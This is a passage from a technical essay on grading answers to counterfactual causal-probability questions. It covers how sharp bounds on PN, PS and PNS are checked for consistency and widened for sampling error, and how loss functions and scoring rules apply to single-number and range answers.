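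Data that satisfy both conditions could have come from one population, but the conditions don't prove that they did. The conditions are often loose, because the permitted range for P(y_x') is as wide as the share of people who take the treatment. In the lawsuit over Mr. A, half of the people took the drug, so any untreated death rate from 1.4% to 51.4% would pass. Even a trial in patients with a far deadlier disease could pass.

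The drug that harms men but not women shows how misleading mismatched data can be. Suppose a question writer accidentally combines the men's trial with the women's survey. P(y_x) is then 0.490, just above its upper limit of 0.489. The excess is tiny compared with the standard error of about 0.016, so the writer would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The writer would conclude from the combined data that the drug saves 28% of men and kills none, when it actually saves 49% and kills 21%.

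### Lower bounds that exceed upper bounds

With exact frequencies, a lower bound can exceed its upper bound only if the data violate one of the two inequalities, but a violation doesn't always make a particular pair of bounds cross. If the control group in the lawsuit had 13 deaths per 1,000 instead of 14, P(y_x') would be below its lower limit of 0.014. The range for PNS would still look normal, at 0.003 to 0.016, but the lower bound on PN would be 2. A grader who looked only at PNS would miss the problem, as would one whose software caps every result at 1 and so reports a PN of 1.

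Comparing the bounds is more useful when the key includes further assumptions. With an instrument, for example, the ranges for people with and without the offer must overlap. If they don't, and sampling error can't explain the gap, the offer is not a valid instrument.

A separate test checks monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment never prevents the outcome. Under this assumption, the outcome rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the two experimental rates: P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x). The men's data fail this test, because 70% of men survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 49% if all take the drug and 21% if none do. So the drug must prevent some men from surviving, provided that the trial and the survey describe the same men. Tian and Pearl point out that if monotonicity is beyond doubt, a violation means instead that the two studies sampled different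 populations.

### Missing groups and ignored confounders

Sometimes the grader knows that the data cover only part of the population. In *Bounds from Incomplete and Subpopulation Data*, Xie and Li give the example of a vaccine for which the government has data on adults but not on young people. Adults make up 63.6% of the population. In an experiment, 76.2% of vaccinated adults stayed healthy, compared with 47.7% of unvaccinated adults. When adults chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated, only 28.1% stayed healthy.

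Tian and Pearl's formula puts PNS for adults between 0.481 and 0.523. The adult data place no limits on PNS for young people, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. PNS for the whole population is therefore between 0.636 × 0.481 = 0.306 and 0.636 × 0.523 + 0.364 = 0.697. A grader who used the adult range for a question about the whole population would wrongly reject answers such as 0.35 and 0.65.

Xie and Li also generated 10,000 random populations with two groups. With experimental and observational data on one group and none on the other, the average width of the range for PNS was 0.585. It fell to 0.334 when they added observational data on the other group, and to 0.205 when they added experimental data instead. They prove that without further assumptions, data on one group never narrow the range for PN, PS or PNS in the other.

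Observational data alone carry a different risk. A confounder is a variable that influences both who takes the treatment and who has the outcome. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, show what happens when an analyst ignores one and assumes exogeneity. In their example, a confounder divides the population into two equal groups:

| | Share exposed | Outcome if exposed | Outcome if not exposed |
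|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The overall outcome rate is 68% among both exposed and unexposed people, so the exposure appears to have no effect. An analyst who assumed exogeneity would put PN between 0 and 0.47. But 80 of every 100 exposed people belong to the first group, where exposure raises the rate by 60 points. Exposure therefore causes at least 48 of the 68 outcomes among those 100 people, and PN is between 0.71 and 1. The two ranges do not overlap, so a grader who used the exogeneity range would fail every correct answer.

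An experiment would have revealed the problem by showing that 50% would have the outcome if everybody were exposed, not 68%. Combining that experiment with the observational data bounds PN between 0.53 and 1, even if nobody has recorded the confounder. This range is wider than necessary, but it contains every correct answer.

Musio and Dawid's other example has both a confounder and a mediator. It shows that leaving out a mediator is much less serious:

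| Variables the analyst uses | Range for PN |
|---|---|
| Confounder and mediator | 0 to 0.21 |
| Confounder only | 0 to 0.53 |
| Mediator only | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Neither | 0.29 to 0.97 |

Without the mediator, the range is wider but still valid. Without the confounder, it excludes every correct answer.

A sample can also be biased because a person's treatment or outcome affects whether they enter it, as when a hospital registry contains only people who became ill. Deja describes work by Zaffalon and colleagues (2023), who extended their expectation-maximization method to such samples and combined them with other data. The ranges for PNS typically narrowed as they added datasets. Like the original method, the extended one gives a range that lies inside the sharp range.

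### How fragile the lawsuit result is

Tian and Pearl conclude that the drug certainly killed Mr. A, "barring sample errors". But the lower bound on PN is a difference of 0.001 between two death rates, divided by 0.001, so small changes in the control group's death rate have a huge effect:

| Deaths per 1,000 without the drug | Formula for the lower bound on PN |
|---|---|
| 13 | 2, which is impossible |
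| 14 | 1 |
| 14.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0 |

One more death per 1,000 lowers the bound from 1 to 0. The bound is also sensitive to the observational data. If 27 of the 1,000 avoiders had died instead of 28, it would be 0.5.

In a control group of 1,000 people, the standard error of the death rate is about 0.0037, or 3.7 deaths per 1,000. The table's rows span only 2 deaths per 1,000, so a trial of this size cannot distinguish them. With a million people in each arm, the standard error falls to about 0.00012, or 0.12 deaths per 1,000, which is small enough to distinguish the rows. Tian and Pearl's table gives deaths "in thousands", which suggests groups of a million, but in the text they describe 2 deaths among 1,000 drug users.

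The standard error of the bound itself is about 4.6 for arms of 1,000 and 0.14 for arms of a million, including the error from an observational study with twice as many people as each arm. PN must lie between 0 and 1, so a standard error of 4.6 makes the estimate uninformative. With the larger samples, the plaintiff could say with 95% confidence that PN is at least 0.76. To show that PN is above one half, the plaintiff would need about 220,000 people in each arm, even if the estimated rates matched the example exactly.

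How to interpret an impossible result also depends on the sample size. With 13 deaths per 1,000 in the control group, the data violate an inequality by 0.001. If each arm has 1,000 people, this is about a fifth of a standard error and no sign that the populations differ. If each arm has a million, it is about seven standard errors, and the grader should conclude that the studies don't match.

Chance violations are common when the true rates lie at the limit. In the lawsuit P(y_x') equals P(x', y) exactly, so about half of all repeat studies would violate the inequality, however large they were. Chance violations are also common in small strata. In Deja's simulations with three hidden types of people, the experimental and observational data matched by design. Yet in samples of 300, the data for an average of 1.2 of the three types violated an inequality, and in samples of 1,500 the average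 was 0.4.

### Why estimated ranges tend to be too narrow

Sampling error also tends to make the estimated range too narrow at both ends. The lower bound on PNS is the largest of four terms. When we estimate the terms from a sample, chance makes some too high and others too low, and the largest estimate is more likely to be one that is too high. Suppose two terms both equal 0.20, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.02. The larger estimate will then average about 0.211. The upper bound is the smallest of four terms, so its estimate tends to be too low.

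The bias is negligible when one term is far larger than the others, as in the trial where 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it. It matters when terms are nearly equal, and Deja notes that it remains comparable to the standard error at every sample size when the ties are exact. A trial with 50% survival in both arms has ties in both the lower and upper bounds on PNS. Strata make the bias worse because each one adds its own estimated maximum and minimum. In one of Deja's simulated settings with 300 people, the true width with the learned strata was 0.194, but the average estimated width was 0.157.

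### Confidence intervals for a range

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of an estimate. If we took many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A partially identified quantity has two estimated bounds, so an analyst has to decide whether the interval should contain the whole identified set or only the true value.

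Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed intervals that cover the true value but not necessarily the whole identified set. If the set is wide, the true value can be close to at most one of its ends, so sampling error can exclude it only on that side. Extending each estimated bound outward by 1.64 standard errors is then enough for 95% coverage. Covering the whole set generally takes 1.96 standard errors, because sampling error at either end can leave part of the set outside the interval.

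For the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21% and 1,000 men in each arm, the standard error is 0.020 for the lower bound on PNS and 0.016 for the upper. The interval for the true value is 0.246 to 0.516, and the interval for the whole identified set is 0.240 to 0.521. The first interval includes each end of the set, taken separately, in 95% of samples, but it includes both ends in only about 90%. The first interval is suitable for judging a single answer, but a grader who will use the same key for many different answers should prefer the second.

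The multiplier of 1.64 is too small when the identified set is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. If the set were a single point, coverage would fall to 90%. Imbens and Manski therefore use a multiplier that rises from 1.64 to 1.96 as the estimated width approaches zero. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on an unstated assumption that the width can be estimated unusually precisely when it is near zero. In practice this holds only if the estimated upper bound can never fall below the estimated lower bound, which is not guaranteed when the bounds come from two separate studies.

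When estimated bounds cross, the usual intervals can mislead. Suppose the lower bound is estimated at 0.34 and the upper bound at 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.02. Moving each bound outward by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval from 0.307 to 0.333, which looks very precise only because the estimated bounds cross. If the lower bound were 0.38, the interval would be empty.

Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, offers a remedy. The analyst also calculates an average of the two bounds, weighted toward the more precise one, and extends it by 1.96 of its own standard errors on each side. The final interval covers both this interval and the original one. For bounds of 0.34 and 0.30 with independent errors, it runs from 0.292 to 0.348. The multiplier of 1.64 has to increase if the errors' correlation is above about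 0.8.

Stoye's interval doesn't fix a key whose data come from different populations. If the true bounds cross, the interval describes a compromise between them, and Stoye acknowledges that its meaning may be unclear. The method also assumes that errors in the estimated bounds follow a normal distribution, which is unlikely when the bounds are maxima or minima of several estimates.

Deja avoids those maxima and minima by dividing the sample in two. It uses one half to choose a term for each bound and the other half to estimate that term. It then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and takes the overlap of the two intervals. Choosing the wrong term makes the interval wider but never invalid, because each term is itself a valid bound on its side.

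In a simulation published in November 2026, Deja compared this method with Imbens and Manski intervals around the ordinary estimated ("plug-in") bounds. Both kinds of interval were supposed to cover each end of the identified set in at least 95% of samples. The plug-in intervals did so in 78.5% to 100% of samples, depending on the sample size and how the strata were formed, and the intervals with separately selected terms did so in 93.0% to 100%. In the worst single settings, coverage fell to 66.5% for the plug-in intervals and 90.0% for those with separately selected terms.

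The plug-in intervals contained the *true* PNS much more reliably, because the true value lay well inside the range in these populations. But a grader can't know that it does, and a system that answers with one of the exact bounds should pass.

The better coverage requires wider intervals. In one setting with three hidden types and samples of 300, the average width was 0.477 with separately selected terms and 0.318 with plug-in bounds. With samples of 1,500, the widths were 0.265 and 0.221. Deja recommends ignoring covariates when a study has fewer than a few hundred people in each arm.

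### How many people a study needs

Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated that estimating the bounds on PNS to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 6,147 people in the experiment and 6,147 in the observational study. The hardest term to estimate is P(y_x) − P(y_x') + P(x, y') + P(x', y), which combines four frequencies. They add the four margins of error, as if every frequency could be off by its full margin in the worst direction at once.

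Errors usually cancel in part, so *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds variances instead, which reduces the requirement to 1,921 people in each study. Both figures assume the worst possible frequencies, so many studies could be smaller. For example, if the upper bound is P(y_x), 385 people in the treated arm are enough.

Both papers tested their sample sizes on the same two simulated populations. With 1,537 people in each study, Li, Mao and Pearl still found some estimated lower bounds above the true PNS. With 6,147, the estimated range contained the true PNS every time. Cheng and colleagues found stable estimates with 1,921 and suggest that 500 may be enough in practice. But they base the lower figure on the average error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. This shows that bias is small at 500 people, but a single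 study could still be far off.

These figures don't apply to PN or PS, whose formulas divide by P(x, y) or P(x', y'). In the lawsuit, estimating the lower bound on PN to within 0.05 would take about 32 million people in each arm and twice as many in the observational study. Cheng and colleagues show that when there are ties, estimated bounds no longer follow a normal distribution and the standard bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, gives wrong intervals. They use a modified simulation method instead.

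### When to fail an answer

A grader should fail an answer only if it lies outside the bounds after widening them for sampling error. For the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21%, Imbens and Manski's method gives these keys for PNS:

| Men in each arm | Answers to accept |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 to 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| Exact rates | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Widening the key to allow for sampling error lets more wrong answers pass. With 100 men in each arm, a system could answer 0.20 and pass, although the estimated rates imply that at least 28% benefit. With 1,000 in each arm, the widened key for PN runs from 0 to 1, which makes the question about Mr. A useless.

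Widening the bounds to allow for sampling error can still leave some answer keys wrong. In a test with 200 questions from separate studies, 95% intervals could exclude the true value in about ten. A grader can use 99% intervals to reduce that number, but this makes the keys even more lenient.

A question writer can avoid the trade-off by stating that the rates are exact for the whole population. The key for PNS is then 0.28 to 0.49, and an answer of 0.25 fails. If the question also uses observational data, the writer still has to check the two inequalities, because invented frequencies can also contradict each other.

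## Turning bounds into a grade

A grader with a reliable key, such as bounds of 0.28 to 0.49 on the share of men a drug saves, still needs a rule for scoring answers. The right rule depends on what the question asks for.

The question "What is the probability that this drug would save a randomly chosen man?" has no single right answer. A question can instead ask for the bounds, meaning the narrowest range that must contain this probability given the trial's exact rates and no further assumptions. The only right answer is then 0.28 to 0.49, which the grader knows.

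A system that answers the probability question with the range 0.28 to 0.49 has given all the information the trial supports. The grader should therefore accept ranges for that question too, or state that the answer must be a single number.

### Scores for a single number

The simplest rule, the membership check, gives full credit to any number inside the bounds and none to any number outside them. It treats 0.50, which may come from careless rounding, the same as 0.95, which would mean that the drug saves almost twice as many men as survive on it.

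A grader can instead measure how far off the answer is. The projection loss is the distance from the answer to the nearest value in the range, so it is zero for any answer inside. The worst-case loss is the distance to the farthest value in the range, which is the largest error the answer could have. Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, study both as ways to train models. For an answer a and a key from L to U, the squared versions are:

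projection loss = the smallest value of (a − θ)² for any θ from L to U

worst-case loss = the largest value of (a − θ)² for any θ from L to U

| Answer | Membership check | Squared projection loss | Worst-case squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.0361 |
| 0.385 | 1 | 0 | 0.0110 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0729 |

The answer 0.55 is 0.06 from the nearest value in the range, 0.49, and 0.27 from the farthest, 0.28.

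The two losses are bounds on the answer's squared error. An answer of 0.55 has a squared error between 0.0036 and 0.0729, and an answer of 0.30 has one between 0 and 0.0361. The trial can't show whether 0.30 or 0.385 is more accurate, because 0.30 is closer if the drug saves fewer than 34.25% of men and 0.385 is closer if it saves more.

The worst-case loss is still lowest at 0.385, the midpoint of the range. The farthest value is always one of the two bounds, and its distance from the answer equals half the width of the range plus the answer's distance from the midpoint. For an answer of 0.30, that distance is 0.105 + 0.085 = 0.19. A model trained to reduce the worst-case loss therefore learns to report midpoints. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for the unsquared version of the loss.

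Someone who must choose a single number may have reason to choose the midpoint, because it can be wrong by at most half the width of the range, while either end can be wrong by the full width (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023, *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets*). If all values in the range are equally likely to be true, the midpoint's average error is also half that of either end. But the trial provides no evidence that the values are equally likely. In Mueller and Pearl's example, adding the survey showed that the drug saves 49% of men and 27.9% of women, so the midpoint of each trial's range was wrong by 10.5 percentage points.

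A grader can also favour the midpoint by accident if it squares an answer's distances to the two bounds before averaging them. The midpoint, 0.385, then gets a loss of 0.0110, while 0.30 gets 0.0183. Averaging the plain distances gives every answer inside the range the same loss, 0.105. Cheng and colleagues prove that this plain average leads to the same trained model as the projection loss, and they warn that squared distances lack this guarantee.

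The worst-case loss also makes it hard to compare scores across questions. If the key is 0 to 1, even the best answer, 0.5, has a squared loss of 0.25, which is higher than the loss for an answer of 0.55 on the drug question. A grader who uses this loss should subtract the lowest loss possible under each key from the answer's loss.

The membership check and the projection loss are both fair for grading single numbers, because each gives every allowed value the same score. The projection loss is better for training because it shows the model which way and how far to move a wrong answer. With real data, the grader would apply either rule to the key already widened for sampling error.

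### Scores for a reported range

If the grader only checks whether a system's range contains the whole key, the system can always pass by answering "0 to 1". Testing range forecasts against events raises the same problem. Under a definition in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a set of range forecasts is calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For example, if a forecaster gives a 60% to 80% chance of rain on each of 100 days, the forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 60 to 80 of them. The paper notes that a forecaster who always answers 0 to 1 is always calibrated.

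The grader therefore needs to penalize excess width as well. The simplest way is to add up the distances between the reported ends and the true ones:

| Reported range | Contains the key? | Ends too far out | Ends too far in | Total distance | Total with "too far in" tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.49 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | Yes | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | No | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
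| 0 to 0.49 | Yes | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.385 only | No | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Under total distance, the range from 0.35 to 0.40 scores better than the range from 0.20 to 0.60, although the narrower range is overconfident and the wider one is valid. Even the single value 0.385 scores better than the valid range from 0 to 0.49.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. The share of men the drug kills equals the share it saves minus 0.28. Someone who believed the range 0.35 to 0.40 would conclude that the drug kills between 7% and 12% of men, when the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Someone who believed 0.20 to 0.60 would think the drug might kill up to 32%, which overstates the possible danger but doesn't hide any of it.

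A grader who considers overconfidence the worse error can multiply the "too far in" distances by a weight. Any weight above 0.19/0.16, or about 1.19, ranks 0.20 to 0.60 above 0.35 to 0.40. Above 0.79/0.16, or about 4.9, the uninformative answer 0 to 1 also ranks above 0.35 to 0.40. For this key, a weight of 3 produces the first ranking but not the second. The weights can also differ between the two ends, for example if a regulator cares most about whether the upper end is high enough.

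The weight also affects what a system should report when its calculation of the bounds is uncertain. With a weight of w, it minimises its expected loss by reporting a lower bound that has, by its own estimate, a 1/(1 + w) chance of being too high. With equal weights (w = 1), this is its median estimate. A weight of 3 lowers the chance to 25%, and a weight of 19 lowers it to 5%. For the upper bound, the same formula gives the chance of being too low.

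The grader can turn the loss into a grade by dividing it by the loss for the answer 0 to 1 and subtracting the result from 1. With a weight of 3, the exact range gets 1, the range 0.20 to 0.60 gets 0.76, and 0.35 to 0.40 gets 0.39. The answer 0 to 1 and any answer with a larger loss get 0. If the key is 0 to 1, this formula divides by zero, and the grader has to score the distance directly.

### When "cannot be determined" is the right answer

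A system may answer that the data don't determine the probability. This is correct if the question asks for one exact value and the answer key is a range, but wrong if the bounds meet. In the lawsuit over Mr. A, for example, the exact rates showed that the drug killed him, so a system that declined to give a probability would have been wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, the answer depends on where the threshold lies:

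| Question about the men's trial | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Does the drug save at least 25% of men? | Yes |
| Does it save at least 40%? | Cannot be determined |
| Does it save more than half? | No |

If the question also includes the men's survey, the drug saves exactly 49%, and the answer to "at least 40%" becomes yes. The grader should therefore treat "cannot be determined" as a claim about the data and check it like any other answer. Giving that answer the same partial credit on every question would reward a system for abstaining even when the data determine the answer.

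"I don't know how to calculate this" is a different answer because it describes the system's own ability. A grader may still want to give it some credit to discourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and saying "I don't know" scores 0.3, answering raises a system's expected score only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right. The grader can distinguish the two kinds of abstention by asking for the range. A system that abstains because the data don't settle the 40% question should be able to report 0.28 to 0.49.

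When a question asks for the range directly, abstaining completely means answering "0 to 1". That answer deserves full credit only if it is the correct range, as it is for the probability of necessity (PN) when a patient chose the drug and the only data come from a trial.

### Learning true values from ranges

A developer might hope that a model trained on many ranges would learn the true values inside them. Machine-learning researchers call this problem "regression with interval targets". In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an annotator who sees a photo of the footballer Pelé can't tell that he was 58 but can say that he was between 40 and 70. Cheng and colleagues train a model to keep its predictions inside such ranges. They use the unsquared projection loss, which is the distance from a prediction outside the range to the nearest bound.

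The method can recover the true values if the ranges vary enough. Suppose three annotators give the age ranges 40 to 70, 55 to 80 and 50 to 60 for the same photo. Only ages from 55 to 60 fit all three, and more ranges could reduce the overlap until only 58 remained.

Cheng and colleagues define the ambiguity degree as the highest probability that any particular wrong value appears in a range along with the true one. They require it to be below 1, so that no wrong value always appears with the true one. They also assume that every range contains the true value and that some model of the chosen type could predict the true values perfectly. Under these conditions, they prove that the model with the lowest expected loss is the one a developer would get by training on the true values.

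They tested the method on AgeDB, a set of face photos with known ages. For each photo, they generated a random range that contained the true age. The table gives the average error in years on new photos:

| What the model learned from | Ranges up to 30 years wide | Ranges up to 70 years wide |
|---|---|---|
| True ages | 7.82 | 7.82 |
| Ranges, with the projection loss | 8.36 | 8.92 |
| Midpoints of the ranges | 8.38 | 9.57 |
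| Lower ends | 9.88 | 14.93 |
| Upper ends | 9.91 | 17.51 |

The model trained on ranges as wide as 70 years was only 1.1 years less accurate than the one trained on true ages. On IMDB-WIKI, a larger set of photos, the error was 8.38 years with true ages. With ranges up to 80 years wide, it was 9.39 for the projection loss and 9.76 for midpoints. The projection loss had no advantage when the task was to rate how similar two sentences are, with ranges up to 4 points wide, where its average error was 0.93 compared with 0.92 for midpoints.

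Midpoints worked fairly well in these tests because the random ranges were as likely to extend above the true value as below it, so the midpoints' errors tended to cancel. With bounds on counterfactual probabilities, the errors may not cancel. If none of the drugs in a training set ever harmed anyone, the true PNS would equal the lower bound in every key from a randomized trial. A model that learned the midpoints would then overestimate every PNS by half the width of its range.

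The ambiguity condition also fails for a sharp range that never changes. The trial's rates always give 0.28 to 0.49, so 0.35 is in the range every time the true value is, and the ambiguity degree is 1. Showing the model this question repeatedly can't help it learn which value in the range is correct, but additional information can exclude 0.35, as the survey did for the men.

If the trial were repeated with new participants, the estimated ranges would vary only because of sampling error, and their endpoints would cluster around the same two bounds. If the true value were at or near one of those bounds, some ranges would exclude it, which violates the assumption that every range contains it.

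A developer can avoid the problem by inventing populations in which the share of each response type is known and training on the true PNS. But the model would learn how the developer chose those shares. If populations with rates of 49% and 21% had PNS values spread evenly from 0.28 to 0.49, training with squared error would teach the model to answer 0.385. With a different mix of populations, it would learn a different answer to the same question.

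### Smoothness as a further assumption

Pukdee and colleagues consider the ambiguity condition unrealistic because it fails even if every range is the true value plus or minus a fixed margin. They assume instead that the true values change smoothly, so similar cases have similar answers. Formally, a function f is m-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x', |f(x) − f(x')| is at most m times the distance between x and x'.

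If we assume that similar cases have similar PNS values, the range for one case can narrow the range for another. Suppose two similar drugs have PNS ranges of 0.28 to 0.49 and 0.45 to 0.60, and we assume their true values differ by at most 0.02. The first drug's PNS must then be at least 0.43, because the second's is at least 0.45. Likewise, the second's must be at most 0.51, because the first's is at most 0.49. The ranges narrow to 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.45 to 0.51.

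Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the true function is among the smooth functions the model can learn, the model's average error is at most the average width of the narrowed ranges plus terms that shrink with more training examples. More examples therefore don't guarantee that the model finds the true values unless the ranges narrow to points. The proof also requires the developer to assume how smooth the function is, and if they assume too much smoothness, the model can't represent the true values.

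The bounds don't show that the assumption is true. The men's and women's trials had almost identical results, yet the drug saves a much larger share of men. If the trial rates are the model's only inputs, a difference of 0.001 in the survival rate on the drug corresponds to a difference of 0.211 in PNS, so m would have to be at least 211.

A smoother model would give nearly the same answer for men and women. If it answered 0.35 for both, it would be wrong about both, but its projection loss would be zero because 0.35 lies inside both trials' ranges. So a low training loss isn't evidence that the true values are smooth. The true values might vary smoothly with the inputs if the inputs included the survey, in which men and women who chose the drug had very different survival rates.

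Pukdee and colleagues also tested their approach on 18 datasets with known true values. They compared ordinary neural networks with networks forced to be smooth, and trained both with the projection loss. They rescaled the true values of each dataset to a standard deviation of 100 and used ranges up to 50 wide. The smooth networks did better on 14 datasets. On the Miami housing data, their average error was 1.01, compared with 1.67 for the ordinary networks. But on a dataset about graphics processors, their error was higher, at 29.8 compared with 25.1. The researchers counted a difference if the averages over five runs, plus or minus one standard error, didn't overlap, which is a lenient test.

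On five other datasets, they compared the projection loss with the worst-case loss and with a third method, which trains several models on the ranges and then trains a final model on their predictions. The average errors were:

| Dataset | Projection loss | Worst-case loss | Trained on other models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Airfoil | 2.46 | 2.65 | 2.42 |
| Concrete | 5.75 | 7.34 | 5.43 |
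| Housing | 5.17 | 6.88 | 5.05 |
| Power plant | 3.40 | 3.47 | 3.33 |

These ranges were random, with the true value equally likely to be anywhere inside. When Pukdee and colleagues placed the true values near the middle, the worst-case loss gave the best results, as expected of a method that learns midpoints. When they placed every true value at the upper end, every method did worse, and the worst-case loss did worst. Someone who has only the ranges can't know where the true values lie within them.

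Widening the ranges also made the projection loss less accurate. When the researchers added half of each range's width to both sides, it became less accurate than the worst-case loss, whose results hardly changed. Loose but valid bounds are safe for grading but give a model less to learn from, so a developer who trains on ranges should use sharp bounds where possible.

### Scoring rules for uncertain forecasters

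The Brier score is a standard way to reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities. It is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.22 for saying 80%. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe.

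Some forecasters believe only that the chance of an event is between 60% and 80%. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, show that no single-number score is strictly proper for such forecasts, so a grader cannot rely on one to reward an honest report of the range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability the forecaster considers possible. They similarly prove that only a score that gives every report the same result meets this condition.

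We can see why by comparing two forecasters, one who believes the chance of rain is 60% to 80% and one who believes it is 70% to 90%. Each must expect to score at least as well with their own range as with the other's. Both requirements apply between 70% and 80%, so the two reports have equal expected scores there. Expected scores are straight-line functions of the chance of rain, so two that are equal between 70% and 80% are equal everywhere, and the two reports get the same score whether or not it rains. A chain of overlapping ranges connects any two ranges, and a similar argument covers single probabilities, so no report can score higher than any other.

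Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of it to argue that two views Jim Joyce holds are incompatible, namely that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that rational beliefs can be imprecise.

One way around the theorem is to specify how a forecaster chooses when the range doesn't determine a single best report. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* considers forecasters who judge each option by its worst expected result. In Singh and colleagues' alternative, the person using the forecast announces how they will combine the probabilities in the range, acts on the result, and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit.

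Announcing one rule for combining the two ends of a range isn't enough to get a forecaster to report the range. If the decision-maker will average the ends, a forecaster who believes the probability is between 60% and 80% can report 70% instead. The decision-maker will take the same action and pay the same amount, but won't learn how uncertain the forecaster was.

Singh and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker choose the weights on the ends of the range at random after receiving the report. The decision-maker tells the forecaster in advance only how likely each choice is. A report of 60% to 80% may then lead the decision-maker to act on any probability in that range, while a report of 70% always leads to 70%. If the payment depends on the Brier score and every split of the weights is equally likely, the forecaster expects a penalty about 0.0033 higher for reporting 70% than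 for reporting the true range. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind is strictly proper if every choice of weights is possible and each probability has its own best action.

This result assumes that the forecaster judges their own prospects using the decision-maker's weights. A forecaster who considered only the worst case might prefer a different report. The method is also far from routine use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest recent work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical and lacking a fully operational protocol.

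More basically, none of these rules can score answers to counterfactual questions, because they all require an observed outcome and no study shows how the same man fares both with and without the drug. This rules out even the ordinary Brier score for a single probability.

A grader can still score the range question, because the impossibility theorems concern attempts to learn a forecaster's private beliefs from an event's outcome. The grader has already computed the correct range and can measure the distance between its ends and the reported ones, which is zero only when the reported range is exactly right.

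The question should therefore be about what the data and stated assumptions imply, not the system's own opinion. A system might draw on other research showing that the drug is harmless and conclude that it saves exactly 28% of men. If the question states only the trial's results, the correct range is still 0.28 to 0.49.

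## What an answer inside the bounds can still get wrong

A grader can check a reported range exactly, but a single number can pass by lying inside the bounds and still be wrong.

### Why the data cannot rank two answers

In the trial where 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is between 0.28 and 0.49. Both endpoints are possible, and so is every value in between, because a population at one endpoint can be mixed with a population at the other. Suppose the drug benefits 28% of men in one population and 49% in the other, and two-thirds of the men come from the first. The survival rates are still 49% and 21%, because both populations have those rates. The share who benefit is 2/3 × 28% + 1/3 × 49%, or 35%.

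The argument works for any data of this kind. Suppose two populations both reproduce all the data, one with a PNS of L and the other with a PNS of U. If a fraction t of the people in a mixture come from the second population, every frequency stays the same and the PNS is (1 − t)L + tU, which takes every value from L to U as t goes from 0 to 1. The argument also covers the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS), because each is a share of a group whose size the data fix. Monotonicity also holds in the mixture, since if the treatment harms nobody in either population, it harms nobody in the mixture.

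Suppose a grader's rule uses only the data and the assumptions, and it gives an answer of 0.35 a higher score than an answer of 0.45. A population with a PNS of 0.45 would have produced the same trial results. The rule would give the same scores for that population, so it would rank a wrong answer above the correct one. The same objection applies to any rule that ranks one answer inside the bounds above another. Such a ranking can come only from a belief about which populations are more likely.

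*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2018) describes the same limit for a Bayesian, who starts with a prior belief about the response types and updates it on data. As the trial grows, the Bayesian becomes certain of the two survival rates, but for any given pair of rates, the belief about how the two potential outcomes are related never changes. Two Bayesians with different priors can therefore end up with different answers, however large the trial. One who started out thinking that drugs rarely harm anyone would end up near 0.28, and one who considered every possible value equally likely would end up with an average of 0.385.

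The argument requires sharp bounds, because if the bounds are loose, a better calculation could reject some of the answers inside them. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) supplies the missing proof that the closed formulas are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes. It also shrinks the linear program. With ten treatments and ten outcomes, the program needs 40 unknowns instead of 100 billion for a question about two potential outcomes.

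Mixing two populations can fail when a causal diagram requires two hidden causes to be independent, because causes that are independent in each population may be correlated in the mixture. There might then be a gap in the possible values between the bounds, and a grader could reject an answer in that gap. To check, the grader would add the answer to the polynomial program as a constraint and see whether any solution remains.

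### Evidence that can separate tied answers

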